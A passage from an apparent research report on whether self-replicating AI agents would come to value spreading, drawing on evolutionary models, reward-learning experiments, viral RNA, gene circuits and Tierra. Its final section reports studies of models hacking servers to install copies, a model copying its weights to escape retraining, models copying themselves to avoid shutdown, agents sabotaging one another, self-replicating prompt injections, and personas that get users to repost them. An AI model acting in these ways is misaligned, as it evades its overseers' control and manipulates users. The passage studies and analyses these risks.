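The added term is an inherited taste for amounts near *s*. If the ancestral information and the individual's own are equally precise, λ is 1/2 and the taste has a weight of 1. The weight rises to 9 if the ancestral information is nine times as precise, and falls to 1/9 if the individual's own is. As the individual's information improves further, the weight approaches zero, leaving a utility for offspring alone.

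Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many to cross. A fixed fear of polar bears does little harm, since hikers rarely have a good reason to approach one. But they often have a good reason to cross a river, and whether a crossing is worth the risk depends on conditions that only they can judge.

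In both this model and Samuelson and Swinkels's, individuals still value offspring. The models explain why they also want other things, which is only part of the fertility puzzle. To explain why so few people want as many children as possible, the models would also have to assume that our ancestors' judgements about future offspring were almost useless, or that the first animals with desires couldn't represent offspring at all. Robson gives some support for the second idea, noting that reward centres lie in evolutionarily ancient parts of the brain, while the frontal lobes, which do much of the reasoning, expanded in humans more recently.

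The order in which utilities and predictions evolve may affect what agents come to like. *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (Korb and Brumley, 2015) simulated the accept-or-reject model with agents that reproduced on a grid and passed on slightly altered utilities and predictions. When utilities evolved before predictions, agents always came to like the actions that helped them reproduce, and they still liked them after their predictions improved. When predictions were instead held fixed, the link between liking and fitness could be positive, negative or absent, though the correlations were only about 0.01.

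Korb and Brumley accept that utilities make up for errors in prediction, but accuse Samuelson and Swinkels of concluding that what animals like has nothing to do with fitness. The accusation seems unfair, because Samuelson and Swinkels say that actions with a large expected benefit tend to have a large utility.

### Searching for good rewards in simulated worlds

Computer scientists have studied the same question with agents that learn. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991), Ackley and Littman gave each simulated agent two neural networks. One rated situations as good or bad and did not change during the agent's life. The other chose actions, and the agent adjusted it to reach situations that the first network rated more highly. Offspring inherited, with mutations, the first network and the second network's starting settings. Populations that could both evolve and learn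 tended to survive longest.

In one long run, selection at first kept the inherited ratings of food nearly constant. Later it kept the inherited behaviour towards food constant instead, and the ratings drifted. By then, the agents were probably born with the right behaviour and no longer needed the ratings to learn it. This resembles the argument from disuse, in which an agent keeps copying itself after losing its original reason to do so. Agents in this world reproduced automatically once they had stored enough energy, so a desire for offspring would have had little effect.

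Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated reward, which an agent learns to seek, from fitness, which the researchers measured. They then searched for the reward that produced the most fitness. In one of their worlds, food was in one corner of a six-by-six grid and water in another. Agents gained fitness only by eating, but couldn't eat while thirsty, and thirst returned at random after each drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and the best was:

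| Agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Although water added nothing to fitness directly, every reward function that beat the best food-only reward penalized thirst. Agents penalized too heavily for thirst didn't eat often enough. The agents still had to learn where the food and water were, because the corners holding them changed from one lifetime to the next.

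In another world, agents had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes mildly attractive even when they were empty. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes and already knew how to open them when food appeared, while agents with the best food-only reward had to start learning then.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues added a harder test in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A worm was at the end of one of three corridors, where the agent couldn't see it from a distance, and after each meal a new worm appeared in a different corridor. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating caught about 1 worm on average, because they kept expecting worms where they had found one before. Agents that moved at random caught about 61. Agents with the best reward, which mainly favoured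 doing things they hadn't done recently, caught about 409.

Nothing reproduced in these experiments, and fitness was just the amount of food eaten. The experiments show which rewards selection would favour if those rewards arose. Singh and colleagues point out that they could have counted births instead of meals. An agent rewarded only for the birth of offspring could then get stuck in the same way.

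*Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes agents that could choose when to mate. When their reward depended on energy, learning made them lose interest in mating, presumably because mating used energy and returned none. This no longer happened once the researchers added a reward for mating itself. So reproduction may need its own reward when it is voluntary and conflicts with an agent's other rewards.

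### Wanting copies or wanting computing power

These results need care when applied to the archive agent, because it replicates to achieve a further goal. Animals value things that lead to replication, but their ancestors had no such goal in replicating. The number of copies the agent makes also determines its success under selection. Computing power and administrators' attention can bring it more copies, much as food can bring an animal more offspring. If the agent's descendants followed the animal pattern exactly, they would come to want computing power or attention for its own sake. They could then lose interest in the archive without ever wanting copies for their own sake.

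In the models, selection favours valuing copies directly when an agent can see the results of its copying quickly and often. People have few children and wait months for each, but an agent could try several ways of copying itself in an afternoon. In Robson and Robalino's example, trying each option 25 times instead of once would reduce the chance of choosing wrongly from one in three to less than one in a hundred. Developers can also train a successor on the records of thousands of copies, which gives it something like the experience of many ancestors. Small samples are therefore a weak reason for an agent that makes its own copies to value proxies instead.

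The argument that selection favours wanting something other than spreading itself is much stronger when someone else makes the copies. Suppose a company decides once a year which model to build its next one from, and the models never learn the outcome. A model could hardly learn by trial and error how to get chosen. But if the company prefers models that users like, selection could favour models that value users' approval, which they can observe in every conversation.

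Proxies also work only in a stable environment. Selection can build in a desire for computing power only if computing power leads to more copies generation after generation. If server owners begin deleting agents that use too much of it, the desire becomes a handicap until selection weakens it. An agent that valued copies directly could change its behaviour as soon as it noticed the deletions. In Rayo and Robson's terms, fast change makes ancestral information less precise, so inherited tastes carry less weight.

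Samuelson and Swinkels think that animals rely on proxies mainly because knowledge is so hard to build into a brain. They note that a summary of what people know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages and would probably still guide us worse than our tastes do. But developers train language models on far more text than that, and this training can give a model a good deal of information about servers and copying before selection among its descendants begins. Animals seem to have had desires first and good predictions later. If a lineage of AI agents starts with good predictions, selection has fewer errors to correct with proxies.

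*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that language models have no drives of their own because their goals come from users' prompts. Even if that is true of existing models, selection over many generations could give their descendants such drives.

The simulated mating experiment suggests that selection might make agents value the act of copying, at least where copying means giving up something they already value. But an agent that enjoys copying may not value the copies themselves. It could enjoy starting copies that never last, much as people enjoy sex that produces no children.

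The original goal could also survive as a proxy for spreading. Suppose that server owners keep only the copies that look after the archive, and that agents tend to underestimate how closely the owners check. Agents that cared only about spreading would sometimes neglect the archive and get deleted. Agents that cared about the archive for its own sake would avoid this mistake, so selection would preserve their concern for the same reason it preserved hunger. This protection would weaken as agents became better at predicting what the owners would do.

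### When an agent understands what produces copies

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the value of proxies changes as agents become more capable. They used the world with three corridors, but let the agents see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead each agent could plan. None of the rewards helped agents that couldn't plan at all. Agents that could plan a few steps ahead often did much better with a reward for exploring, sometimes matching agents that planned two steps further but were rewarded only for eating. For agents that could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no reward was better than the one for eating.

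They also tested agents that couldn't see the worm. With the best reward for exploring and eating, these agents caught about 75 worms per thousand steps. An agent that could keep track of which corridors it had already checked caught about 115. A good proxy made up for much of what the simpler agents lacked, but they still did worse than the agent that understood its situation.

This suggests that proxies help most at intermediate levels of ability. An agent that fully understood how its actions affected its number of copies would gain nothing from also valuing computing power. In the model of Samuelson and Swinkels, it would do strictly better by valuing copies alone.

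However, that model doesn't include an agent that copies itself to achieve something else. An instrumental spreader whose goal always calls for more copies would benefit from the same understanding. Better understanding therefore weakens the case for proxies, but it doesn't give terminal spreaders any new advantage over this kind of instrumental spreader.

An agent's wants also don't change just because it understands how it reproduces. People know how they reproduce, and have used that knowledge to have sex without having children. An agent that had come to value computing power because it used to lead to copies might learn to gather servers and leave them empty. It would make fewer copies than an agent that understood less. Any relative that wanted copies directly would have a large advantage over it, but so would one that still needed copies to build an ambitious archive.

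Contraception may have started a similar process in people. When sex usually led to children, a strong wish for children had little effect on how many a person had. Now it can have a large effect, and if such wishes are partly heritable, selection should make them more common. But reliable contraception has existed for only a few human generations, so today's low fertility is weak evidence about whether this will happen. A lineage of AI agents might go through as many generations in a few days.

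## Replicators that lost their original function

Simple replicators can show what selection does to a function when no motives are involved. A strand of viral RNA, a ring of DNA in a bacterium and a short computer program can all multiply, and can all carry material that doesn't help them do so. Over tens or hundreds of generations, such material tends to disappear if it slows copying and keeping it brings no advantage. This is the simplest form of displacement, with a function in place of a goal. Because these replicators don't value anything, they can't show whether something could come to value copying.

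### Viral RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and carries genes for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the strand. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked how these strands would change if they had only to obey "the Biblical injunction, multiply", and to obey it as fast as they could.

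The researchers put a little of the RNA in a quarter of a millilitre of liquid with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes at 35°C, they moved 8 percent of the mixture to a fresh tube that contained new enzyme and building blocks but no new RNA. They repeated this 74 times. Any kind of RNA therefore had to multiply 12.5-fold in each tube to maintain its numbers. They also shortened the time in each tube to 15 minutes, then 10, 7 and finally 5, so that the molecules that were copied fastest would keep their advantage.

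The RNA soon lost its original function. After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could make new viruses. By the ninth, the researchers found no RNA of the original length, and by the 74th the molecules had lost 83 percent of it. (*Viruses and Evolution* gives the final length as 218 nucleotides, the units of RNA, but 17 percent of Qβ's 4,217 nucleotides would be about 700.)

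The final RNA grew in total mass 2.6 times as fast as the original. Each molecule was only 17 percent as long, so about 15 times as many new molecules formed in the same time. Shortening alone would have produced six times as many. Mills and colleagues suggest that the molecules had also become better at interacting with the replicase.

In a bacterium, a strand needed the coat genes to make a complete virus by itself. But the tube contained no bacteria to infect and no machinery for making proteins, so the coat genes did nothing there. The replicase gene was also useless, because the researchers supplied the enzyme. All the genes still took time to copy, so a strand that lost them by accident was copied faster.

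The final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase must recognise to copy a strand, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. The same review describes a version of the experiment with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly blocks copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and resisted the chemical better. Selection in a test tube could therefore build up a useful trait as well as remove those no longer needed.

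An archive agent's descendants could similarly lose the archive's files and the code that serves them to readers, whether or not they came to value copying.

### Bacteria that stop glowing

Engineers who put useful genes into bacteria often lose them in much the same way. They may insert a genetic circuit (a set of genes designed to work together) on plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the bacterium's chromosome. Running the circuit ties up ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery, and usually brings the cell no benefit. A cell with a broken circuit can therefore divide faster, and its descendants take over the culture.

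Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010), in *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, measured how quickly this happens. Their circuit T9002 made *E. coli* glow green when a particular chemical was present. Each day they diluted the cultures a thousandfold and let them regrow, which took about ten generations. They defined a circuit's half-life as the number of generations until the glow fell to half its initial level.

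The T9002 circuit had a half-life of about 7 generations and had stopped working entirely by the 20th. All nine populations had lost the same stretch of DNA. The circuit contained two identical terminators, sequences that mark where a gene ends, and the cell's copying machinery can slip from one to the other and leave out the DNA between them. The researchers therefore tried replacing the second terminator.

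| Version of T9002 | Repeated DNA in its terminators | Initial glow | Half-life in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 129 base pairs | Full | 7 |
| C | 41 base pairs | About the same | 7 |
| E | None | About the same | 17 |
| F | None | About a quarter | 125 |

Shortening the repeat didn't help, but removing it more than doubled the half-life. Other mutations then broke the circuit, though they arose less often. The further improvement from version E to version F probably came from the weaker glow, which put less burden on the cell. This burden also explains why the original circuit lasted much longer when the researchers grew the bacteria without the triggering chemical. After 300 generations, those bacteria could still produce about half the original glow when the researchers added the chemical.

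### How cost and mutation rate set the pace

A simple model shows why reducing the cost can matter so much. The earlier archive calculation began with terminal spreaders already at 1 percent of the population, whereas a new circuit begins with no broken copies. Suppose that broken copies leave 1 + *s* successors for every one that a working copy leaves, and that a small fraction *u* of working copies' successors are broken. After *t* generations, the ratio of broken to working copies is roughly

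*u* × [(1 + *s*)ᵗ − 1] / *s*

Setting this equal to 1 gives the time until half the population is broken:

*t* ≈ ln(1 + *s*/*u*) / ln(1 + *s*)

The next table gives that time in generations.

| Extra successors left by broken copies | 1 in 10,000 successors breaks | 1 in 100,000 breaks | 1 in a million breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 690 | 930 |
| 10% | 72 | 97 | 121 |
| 40% | 25 | 31 | 38 |

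If broken copies have a 10 percent advantage, making mutations ten times rarer delays the loss of function by only about 24 generations, because the broken copies start from a smaller number but still multiply exponentially. Cutting the advantage from 10 percent to 1 percent makes the function last about seven times as long. This fits what happened to T9002, where removing the repeated DNA added only about ten generations while the circuit remained a heavy burden on the cell.

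The formula assumes a population so large that broken copies appear immediately. In a small population, the first one may take a long time to appear. Radde, Mortensen and colleagues (2024) compared simulations with and without this element of chance in *Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks defines an evolutionary limit*. Without it, the simulated circuits generally failed too soon, especially at low mutation rates. When chance was included, an unusually early mutation sometimes broke a circuit sooner than expected.

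Radde and colleagues also estimated how many generations a circuit has to survive to be useful. Growing a single cell into a visible colony takes about 23 divisions, filling a test tube about 34, and filling a 1,000-litre tank about 56. So a circuit that works in a laboratory can fail in a factory, even with the same growth burden and mutation rate, because the factory needs more generations.

The simulations predict that if mutations break a circuit in one cell division in 100,000, a circuit that slows growth by half or more will usually fail before the cells fill the test tube. The researchers then measured 301 plasmids from a public collection of genetic parts. Of these, 59 clearly slowed growth, but none clearly did so by more than 45 percent. Designs that slowed growth more may have broken down before anyone could add them to the collection.

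### Tying survival to the function

Engineers can make a circuit last longer by reducing the number of mutants or the advantage that mutants have. The obvious way to remove that advantage is to make cells depend on the circuit for survival, but this is harder than it sounds.

Sleight and colleagues tried to preserve a circuit that made bacteria glow by adding a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin. Both genes relied on the same promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene, so kanamycin should have killed any cell in which a mutation disabled the promoter. Yet the circuit's half-life was 78 generations with kanamycin and 71 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version that joined the two proteins did little better. The glow did remain stronger in the long run with kanamycin, but mutations in the chromosome apparently gave some bacteria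 another way to resist it.

*Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits* (Byrom and Darlington, 2025) describes a similar problem with another design, which used one promoter for both a glowing protein and antibiotic resistance. The promoter survived, but mutations could still disable the site where ribosomes begin making the glowing protein. In both designs, cells needed antibiotic resistance to survive but could keep it while losing the glow. Similarly, if a host keeps every archive agent that answers a daily test query, the agents could lose all the files that the query doesn't check.

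A closer link between the engineered gene and the bacteria's survival worked better in *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes* (Chlebek, Leonard and colleagues, 2023). Cells read DNA three letters at a time, so the same stretch can encode two proteins if cells read it from two starting points one letter apart. The researchers placed the gene for a toxin, meant as a kill switch, inside the gene for an enzyme that makes isoleucine, a nutrient the bacteria need. They also deleted the bacteria's own means of making isoleucine. Many mutations that would disable the toxin now also damaged the enzyme, and without added isoleucine the affected bacteria could not grow.

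The kill switch lasted for more than 130 generations, partly because it became weaker. Most populations acquired mutations that reduced production from the combined gene, so the bacteria made less toxin and gained less from losing it. An overlap can also help preserve a gene without selecting against every harmful mutation. *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications* describes another overlapping gene in which only 13 percent of mutations slowed growth more than tenfold. That gene lasted over 150 generations, compared with 50 without the overlap.

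Reducing the burden a function places on the cell can also help preserve it when survival doesn't depend on it. Byrom and Darlington simulated gene circuits that reduce their own activity when the cell grows slowly or when they have already made plenty of protein. The three best designs had more than three times the half-life of an uncontrolled circuit with the same initial output. Cells with broken circuits still took over eventually, but their advantage was smaller.

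### Mitochondria that copy well and respire badly

A function can harm a replicator's chances at one level of selection and help them at another. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy by respiration, have their own DNA, and a yeast cell contains many copies of it. Selection within the cell favours a defective copy that multiplies faster than the others, and that copy can replace them even if the cell then loses its ability to respire. But yeast that can't respire grows more slowly where oxygen is available, so selection between cells tends to favour those with working mitochondria.

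In an experiment published in 2002, Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke tested how population size affects this conflict. They started with yeast cells that contained both working and defective mitochondrial DNA and grew them in populations of different sizes. The ability to respire disappeared only in small populations.

In a small population, chance has more influence on which cells leave descendants, so the advantage of being able to respire has less effect. Inside each cell, the defective DNA still multiplies faster. Taylor and colleagues also followed mitochondrial mutations that made yeast resistant to an antibiotic. Those mutations didn't become more or less common under any of the conditions, which suggests that small populations don't favour mitochondrial mutations in general.

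Animals show the same conflict. Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson (2024), in *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans*, studied a mitochondrial deletion that had risen to 90 percent of the copies within a small worm's cells, although it significantly reduced the worms' fitness. *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* describes a type of mitochondrial DNA that spreads within the cells of Australian starlings and does the birds some harm.

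Servers could act as cells for archive agents. On each server, copies that drop the files might multiply faster than those that keep them, until the owner finds the archive missing and shuts the server down. Across thousands of servers, these shutdowns would steadily favour agents that keep their files, but if there were only three servers, a power failure might remove the last working archive while a server with no files survived.

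Reproduction can also limit the spread of defective replicators. *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection* tracked defective mitochondrial DNA from parent to offspring in isolated lines of worms. The share of defective DNA fell between parent and embryo, so the worms' reproductive cells seem to filter out some of it. An individual can therefore accumulate defects during its life without passing them all on.

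### Programs that lost their own copying code

In software, a replicator can even lose the ability to copy itself. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, in which Ray placed an 80-instruction program. The program measured its own length, reserved a space of that size and copied itself there. Tierra introduced occasional random errors, and once its memory was nearly full, it deleted programs, usually the oldest or those that had made the most errors. Programs couldn't overwrite one another, but they could run one another's code.

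A single changed bit could turn the marker for the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45 into its offspring. The offspring had no copying routine, so it could reproduce only if it found the routine in a nearby program and ran that.

Ray called these short programs parasites. They copied faster than their hosts, but once hosts became scarce, most parasites couldn't find a copying routine and died out. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again. The parasites' advantage therefore depended on other programs keeping the routine that parasites had lost. In some runs, hosts evolved immunity to parasites or used the parasites' processor time to make more copies of themselves.

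Short programs reproduced faster because Tierra gave every program the same amount of processor time. The University of Delaware's *Messenger* reported that the smallest program that evolved had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the original. But when Ray gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, long runs ended with programs of 400 to 800 instructions. When longer programs received more time per instruction, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. So selection for copying doesn't always favour smaller replicators. If an archive agent's host gave it enough extra computing time for each file it held, carrying the archive might not slow its copying.

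Ray designed the original program only to copy itself, so the parasites had no other function to lose. They lost copying code because their neighbours supplied it, just as Qβ's RNA lost a gene for part of its replicase because the researchers supplied the enzyme.

Agents could lose the desire to spread in the same way. If administrators or other agents will copy an agent anyway, wanting copies and planning how to get them may use computing time without producing more copies. Selection could then favour simpler agents that neither look after the archive nor value spreading.

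## AI systems and AI personas that spread

Unlike viral RNA and Tierra's programs, language models can follow instructions and make plans. Researchers have seen them copy themselves to new servers, release self-copying programs and reproduce in a simulated world. In 2025, some chatbot characters spread online because their users kept reposting them. In each case, something may have valued spreading as an end, or the spread may have come from an instruction, another task or people's habit of reposting.

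### Copying on instruction

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers told language models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working model on it. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests. Some models often refused, so the table gives the results with and without refusals.

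| Model doing the copying | Weights it installed | Success rate when it didn't refuse | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0 of 50 |
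| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 16 of 59 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% | 0 of 26 |

The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and couldn't transfer their own weights, so the researchers had them install another company's model, Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download. The Qwen models copied themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81 percent, up from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, which was released nine months earlier. Newer models can probably do better.

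The copies could also make further copies. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada, and within 2 hours and 41 minutes it had spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy setting up the next. Each agent passed on the original prompt along with the weights, so the last copy had the same weights and the same instruction to spread as the first. This instruction is enough to explain why the chain continued. To find out whether a copy was inclined to spread, someone would have to start it without the prompt.

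Air and colleagues say they measured whether models can replicate, not whether they are inclined to. They cite the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations, even as measured replication ability rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

Palisade's servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple weakness and no further defences, and the researchers told the models which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a vulnerable machine with processors powerful enough to run it, and the largest Qwen model's files take up about 119 gigabytes. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School, who called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from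 one computer to another. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues' *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one they built, which runs language models on the machines it has infected and uses them to plan its next steps. They designed it to spread, so its success is not evidence that the language models have a motive to spread.

Models had copied themselves in easier conditions a year earlier. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told 32 models to replicate themselves on a machine they could already log in to, and gave each ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once. Two of them succeeded seven times out of ten, and a model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded three times.

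*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". It weighs the results of Pan and colleagues against RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests that measured the necessary skills separately, in which models lacked some of them. The assessment leaves out Palisade's experiment, which tested the steps together. That experiment showed that models can copy themselves onto weakly protected machines, but not whether they could keep doing so while people tried to stop them.

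### Copying as a means

Pan and colleagues also tested only one model, Qwen2.5-72B, in a situation where nobody told the system to copy itself. The system read a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut down its old version. The researchers asked it to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade. It reasoned that a shutdown would interrupt those processes, and copied itself to another server.

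The system chose to copy itself, but the decision was less spontaneous than Pan and colleagues suggest. The researchers had asked it to keep running, and a second copy was one way to do that. The idea may also have come from the notice, which gave the old version's "self-replication risk" as the reason for the upgrade. In another trial, the researchers told the same model to prevent anyone from killing its process, and it arranged for a new instance to start whenever they killed the old one. In both trials, copying served an aim that the researchers had supplied.

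Some models have tried to copy themselves to protect aims of their own. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out of the developer's control in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. This is what we would expect from Bostrom's argument about protecting one's goals. The difference between the conditions also suggests that copying was a means, because a model that valued copies as an end would have had a reason to make them in the control condition too.

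More ordinary tasks can also lead to copying. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on tasks resembling routine management of an online service. In one, an agent had to keep its service responding within 50 milliseconds as demand rose and fell. It could start more copies of its own service, but its instructions didn't tell it to. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to start more copies than the task needed.

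The number of copies varied greatly by model. Over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies and never exceeded the required number. Qwen2.5-72B made 66 and exceeded the required number in every run. GPT-4o exceeded it in only one run, but apparently by a wide margin, since it made 38 copies in total.

An agent may keep adding instances because it is unsure whether it has fixed a slow service, so surplus copies don't necessarily show that it treats spreading as an end in itself. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that reasoning may make a model more confident that it has finished. In their tests, Qwen3-32B overshot in 80 percent of runs when it reasoned before acting and in 100 percent when it didn't, and a smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern. Each condition had ten runs, however, so each difference amounts to only two runs.

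The researchers also gave four of the models conflicting instructions. In one version they forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, and in another they added a threat of shutdown. None of the four models copied itself more often in either version, and two copied themselves much less. A model with a strong wish to survive through copies might have copied itself more under the threat, but it might also have held back to avoid being shut down. A clearer test would be to let demand fall, make surplus copies a disadvantage, and see whether the agent removed them.

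Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a case in which agents removed what they had spread. The researchers asked three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. As their work kept disappearing, the agents concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another for up to four hours, in some cases with self-replicating programs.

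These programs were copies of small tools the agents had written, not copies of Claude. They protected one agent's version of the software and destroyed the others', so spreading them was a means to an end. Many runs ended in a truce, in which agents often deleted their malicious programs, apologised and asked for a human to decide. We would expect agents to delete the programs after the conflict if they valued them only as weapons.

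Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and the outcomes varied widely between models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. An agent that never reaches a truce may leave its programs running, though this could be because it still expects an attack.

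### Text that agents copy

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found "self-replicating prompt injections". A prompt injection is planted text, in an email for example, that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), these injections made agents carry out an unwanted action and repeat the injected text in their own emails, files or messages. In one simulation, a user asked an agent to answer an email and book a training session. The agent's reply included the injected text, so the recipient's agent could in principle have copied it again.

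OpenAI's examples showed one agent repeating the text, not a chain of agents passing it on, and OpenAI had seen no effects outside simulations. The case still shows clearly how text could spread without the user, the agent or the text itself having a motive to spread it. The user wanted a training session, and the agent was following what it took to be instructions.

OpenAI found the self-spreading text with GPT-Red, an automated system that looks for weaknesses in other models. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had trained the attacking model with the added objective of getting its target to repeat the injection where others could read it. The attacking model is therefore more likely to have had a motive for spreading the text than the agents it fooled. But training rewarded it for spreading a text, not for copying itself, and a model can earn that reward without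 valuing the copies as an end.

OpenAI now trains its models on these injections so that they learn to resist them. This should make accidental copying less common, but it would do less to stop agents that understand a text and repeat it because they agree with it.

### Reproduction in a simulated world

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, August 2025) describes a simulation in which language models reproduced without being told to. The models controlled creatures in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. The creatures used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather food, share it, attack one another or reproduce.

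When food was plentiful, the creatures reproduced and shared. When food was very scarce, the strongest models attacked others in more than 80 percent of cases. In another test, the researchers told creatures to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly zone, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 percent to 33 percent. Masumori and Ikegami speak of survival instincts and a reproductive drive, and suggest that models pick up such tendencies from their training text.

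A simpler explanation is that reproduction was one of the few actions available. A model that picked actions at random would reproduce fairly often, and one with no other goal would have little reason to avoid it. The models were also trained on a lot of text about animals and simulations like this one, and in most of it, a creature with spare energy has offspring. A model may have reproduced because it was continuing that familiar story.

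Imitation doesn't rule out a motive, because a model could learn to value offspring from human text. But it would have to pursue them even when the situation no longer resembled familiar stories about reproduction. Researchers could test this by giving reproduction a meaningless name and offering a second action that uses the same energy but has no effect. If the models used both equally often, a reproductive drive would be a poor explanation. The case for a drive would be much stronger if they preferred reproducing even when it interfered with an assigned task, and found another way to do it when the researchers removed the usual one.

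The treasure test comes closer to this, because the creatures gave up a task to avoid dying. But a dead creature can't bring back treasure, so they may have refused because the task seemed impossible. The test also concerned survival, and an agent can value its own survival without caring about having offspring.

### Personas that get users to repost them

The best-known case of AI characters spreading outside a laboratory began in 2025. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published that September, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts of people who had become deeply involved with a chatbot. In many cases, the chatbot had taken on a lasting character, or persona, that persuaded its user to promote certain causes, including "awakening" more such personas. Lopez called them spiral personas because they tended to use mystical language, especially about spirals.

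The users did most of the copying. They posted the personas' writings online, along with "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another conversation or model. Lopez thought that some of these relationships did the user no harm, but that most were parasitic, because the persona gained at the user's expense.

A persona that asks its user to help awaken others might be treating spreading as an end, or as a means to something else it talks about, such as recognition for AI systems. The request might also be part of a role the model is playing because the user seems to enjoy it. Lopez worked from posts, which aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. To find out, one would have to take a persona that says it spreads for the sake of AI rights, for instance, convince it that more copies would damage that cause, and see whether it still asks its user to spread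 it.

Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues for focusing on the pattern of text that gets copied from one conversation to the next rather than on the persona, which is more like a symptom that the text produces in a model. A persona could spread the text while wanting only to comfort its user, just as someone with a cold spreads the virus by coughing without wanting to infect anyone.

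A persona's sincerity is much less reassuring than it seems, because selection can favor honest personas whose traits get them copied. Suppose a company detected and removed every persona that deceives people in order to spread, and two honest personas remained. One likes to help with gardening. The other fears being forgotten, says so truthfully, and hopes somebody will keep its words. Users who feel sorry for the second persona will repost it more often, even though it has no plan to use them. If the reposts bring out similar personas elsewhere, the fear of being forgotten will become more common.

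Even if bad intent were screened out, selection would therefore still favour sincere preferences that lead people to make copies. A persona could sincerely hold its wish to be remembered as a terminal value. Similarly, a successor to the report's archive agent could love the archive and also sincerely hope that every administrator will install a copy of the agent, and a test for deception would not detect a problem.

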